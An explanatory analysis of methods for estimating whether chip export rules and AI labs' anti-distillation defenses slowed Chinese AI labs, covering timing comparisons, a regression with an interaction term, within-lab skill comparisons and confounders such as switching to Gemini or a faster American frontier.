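Because the controls started on different dates, researchers could compare what happened after each one. Anthropic tightened its defenses against distillation in October 2026, and existing data centers have until February 2027 to comply with the chip rule. Between those dates, labs have less to distill but can keep using most of the foreign chips they already rent, so a slowdown then would suggest that the defenses caused it. But the period is short, and training a large model can take months. Companies also act before deadlines, and the Business Times reports that Asian data centers are already sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand.

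Another approach is to compare labs that depend on foreign data centers with labs that don't. Suppose that after the rule, the dependent labs go from 4 months behind to 8, and the others go from 6 to 7. Whatever affected both groups added one month, so the rule added the other three. This works only if both groups' lags would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

To separate both controls and their interaction, a researcher could fit

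change in lag = a + b·R + c·D + d·R·D

where *R* is the share of its computing power that a lab rented abroad and *D* is the share of its training data that came from American models. The number *a* covers anything that affects every lab, *b* and *c* are the separate effects, and *d* is the interaction. There are only about seven leading Chinese labs, and none of them publishes *R* or *D*. The two may also go together. Alibaba ran by far the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic reported, and The Business Times cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data center. If the heaviest distillers are also the heaviest renters, the formula can't tell the two effects apart.

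Comparing skills within one lab avoids some of these problems. If the October safeguards worked, skills the lab had been learning from a stronger model, such as coding, should improve more slowly than its other skills. A shortage of chips or money would presumably slow both. The comparison would still understate the safeguards' effect, because reasoning learned from a stronger model carries over to other subjects.

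Labs can also switch to another teacher model. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down. A finding of no slowdown after October might only show that Gemini is a good substitute. If Google tightens its defenses, researchers can also look for a slowdown after that date.

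Other changes can hide or imitate the effect of a control. More chips from Huawei, legal sales of Nvidia's H200 or a large investment would help a Chinese lab and make the controls look weaker than they are. The controls would also look weaker if American labs held back their best models, which scaling01 thinks is the most likely reason that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up.

A faster American frontier has the opposite effect. Suppose the frontier and a Chinese lab both gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, and the lab is 7 points, or six months, behind. If the frontier speeds up to 20 points a year and the lab stays at 14, the lab is 13 points behind a year later, which is a lag of 7.8 months. The lag has grown by almost two months, although no control has slowed the lab.

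Researchers could avoid this by comparing a lab with its own past. If Moonshot fell well below its earlier pace of 14 points a year, faster progress at the American frontier would not explain the slowdown. But a lab that learns from American models should speed up when those models improve, so its past pace also depends partly on how fast American labs were advancing.
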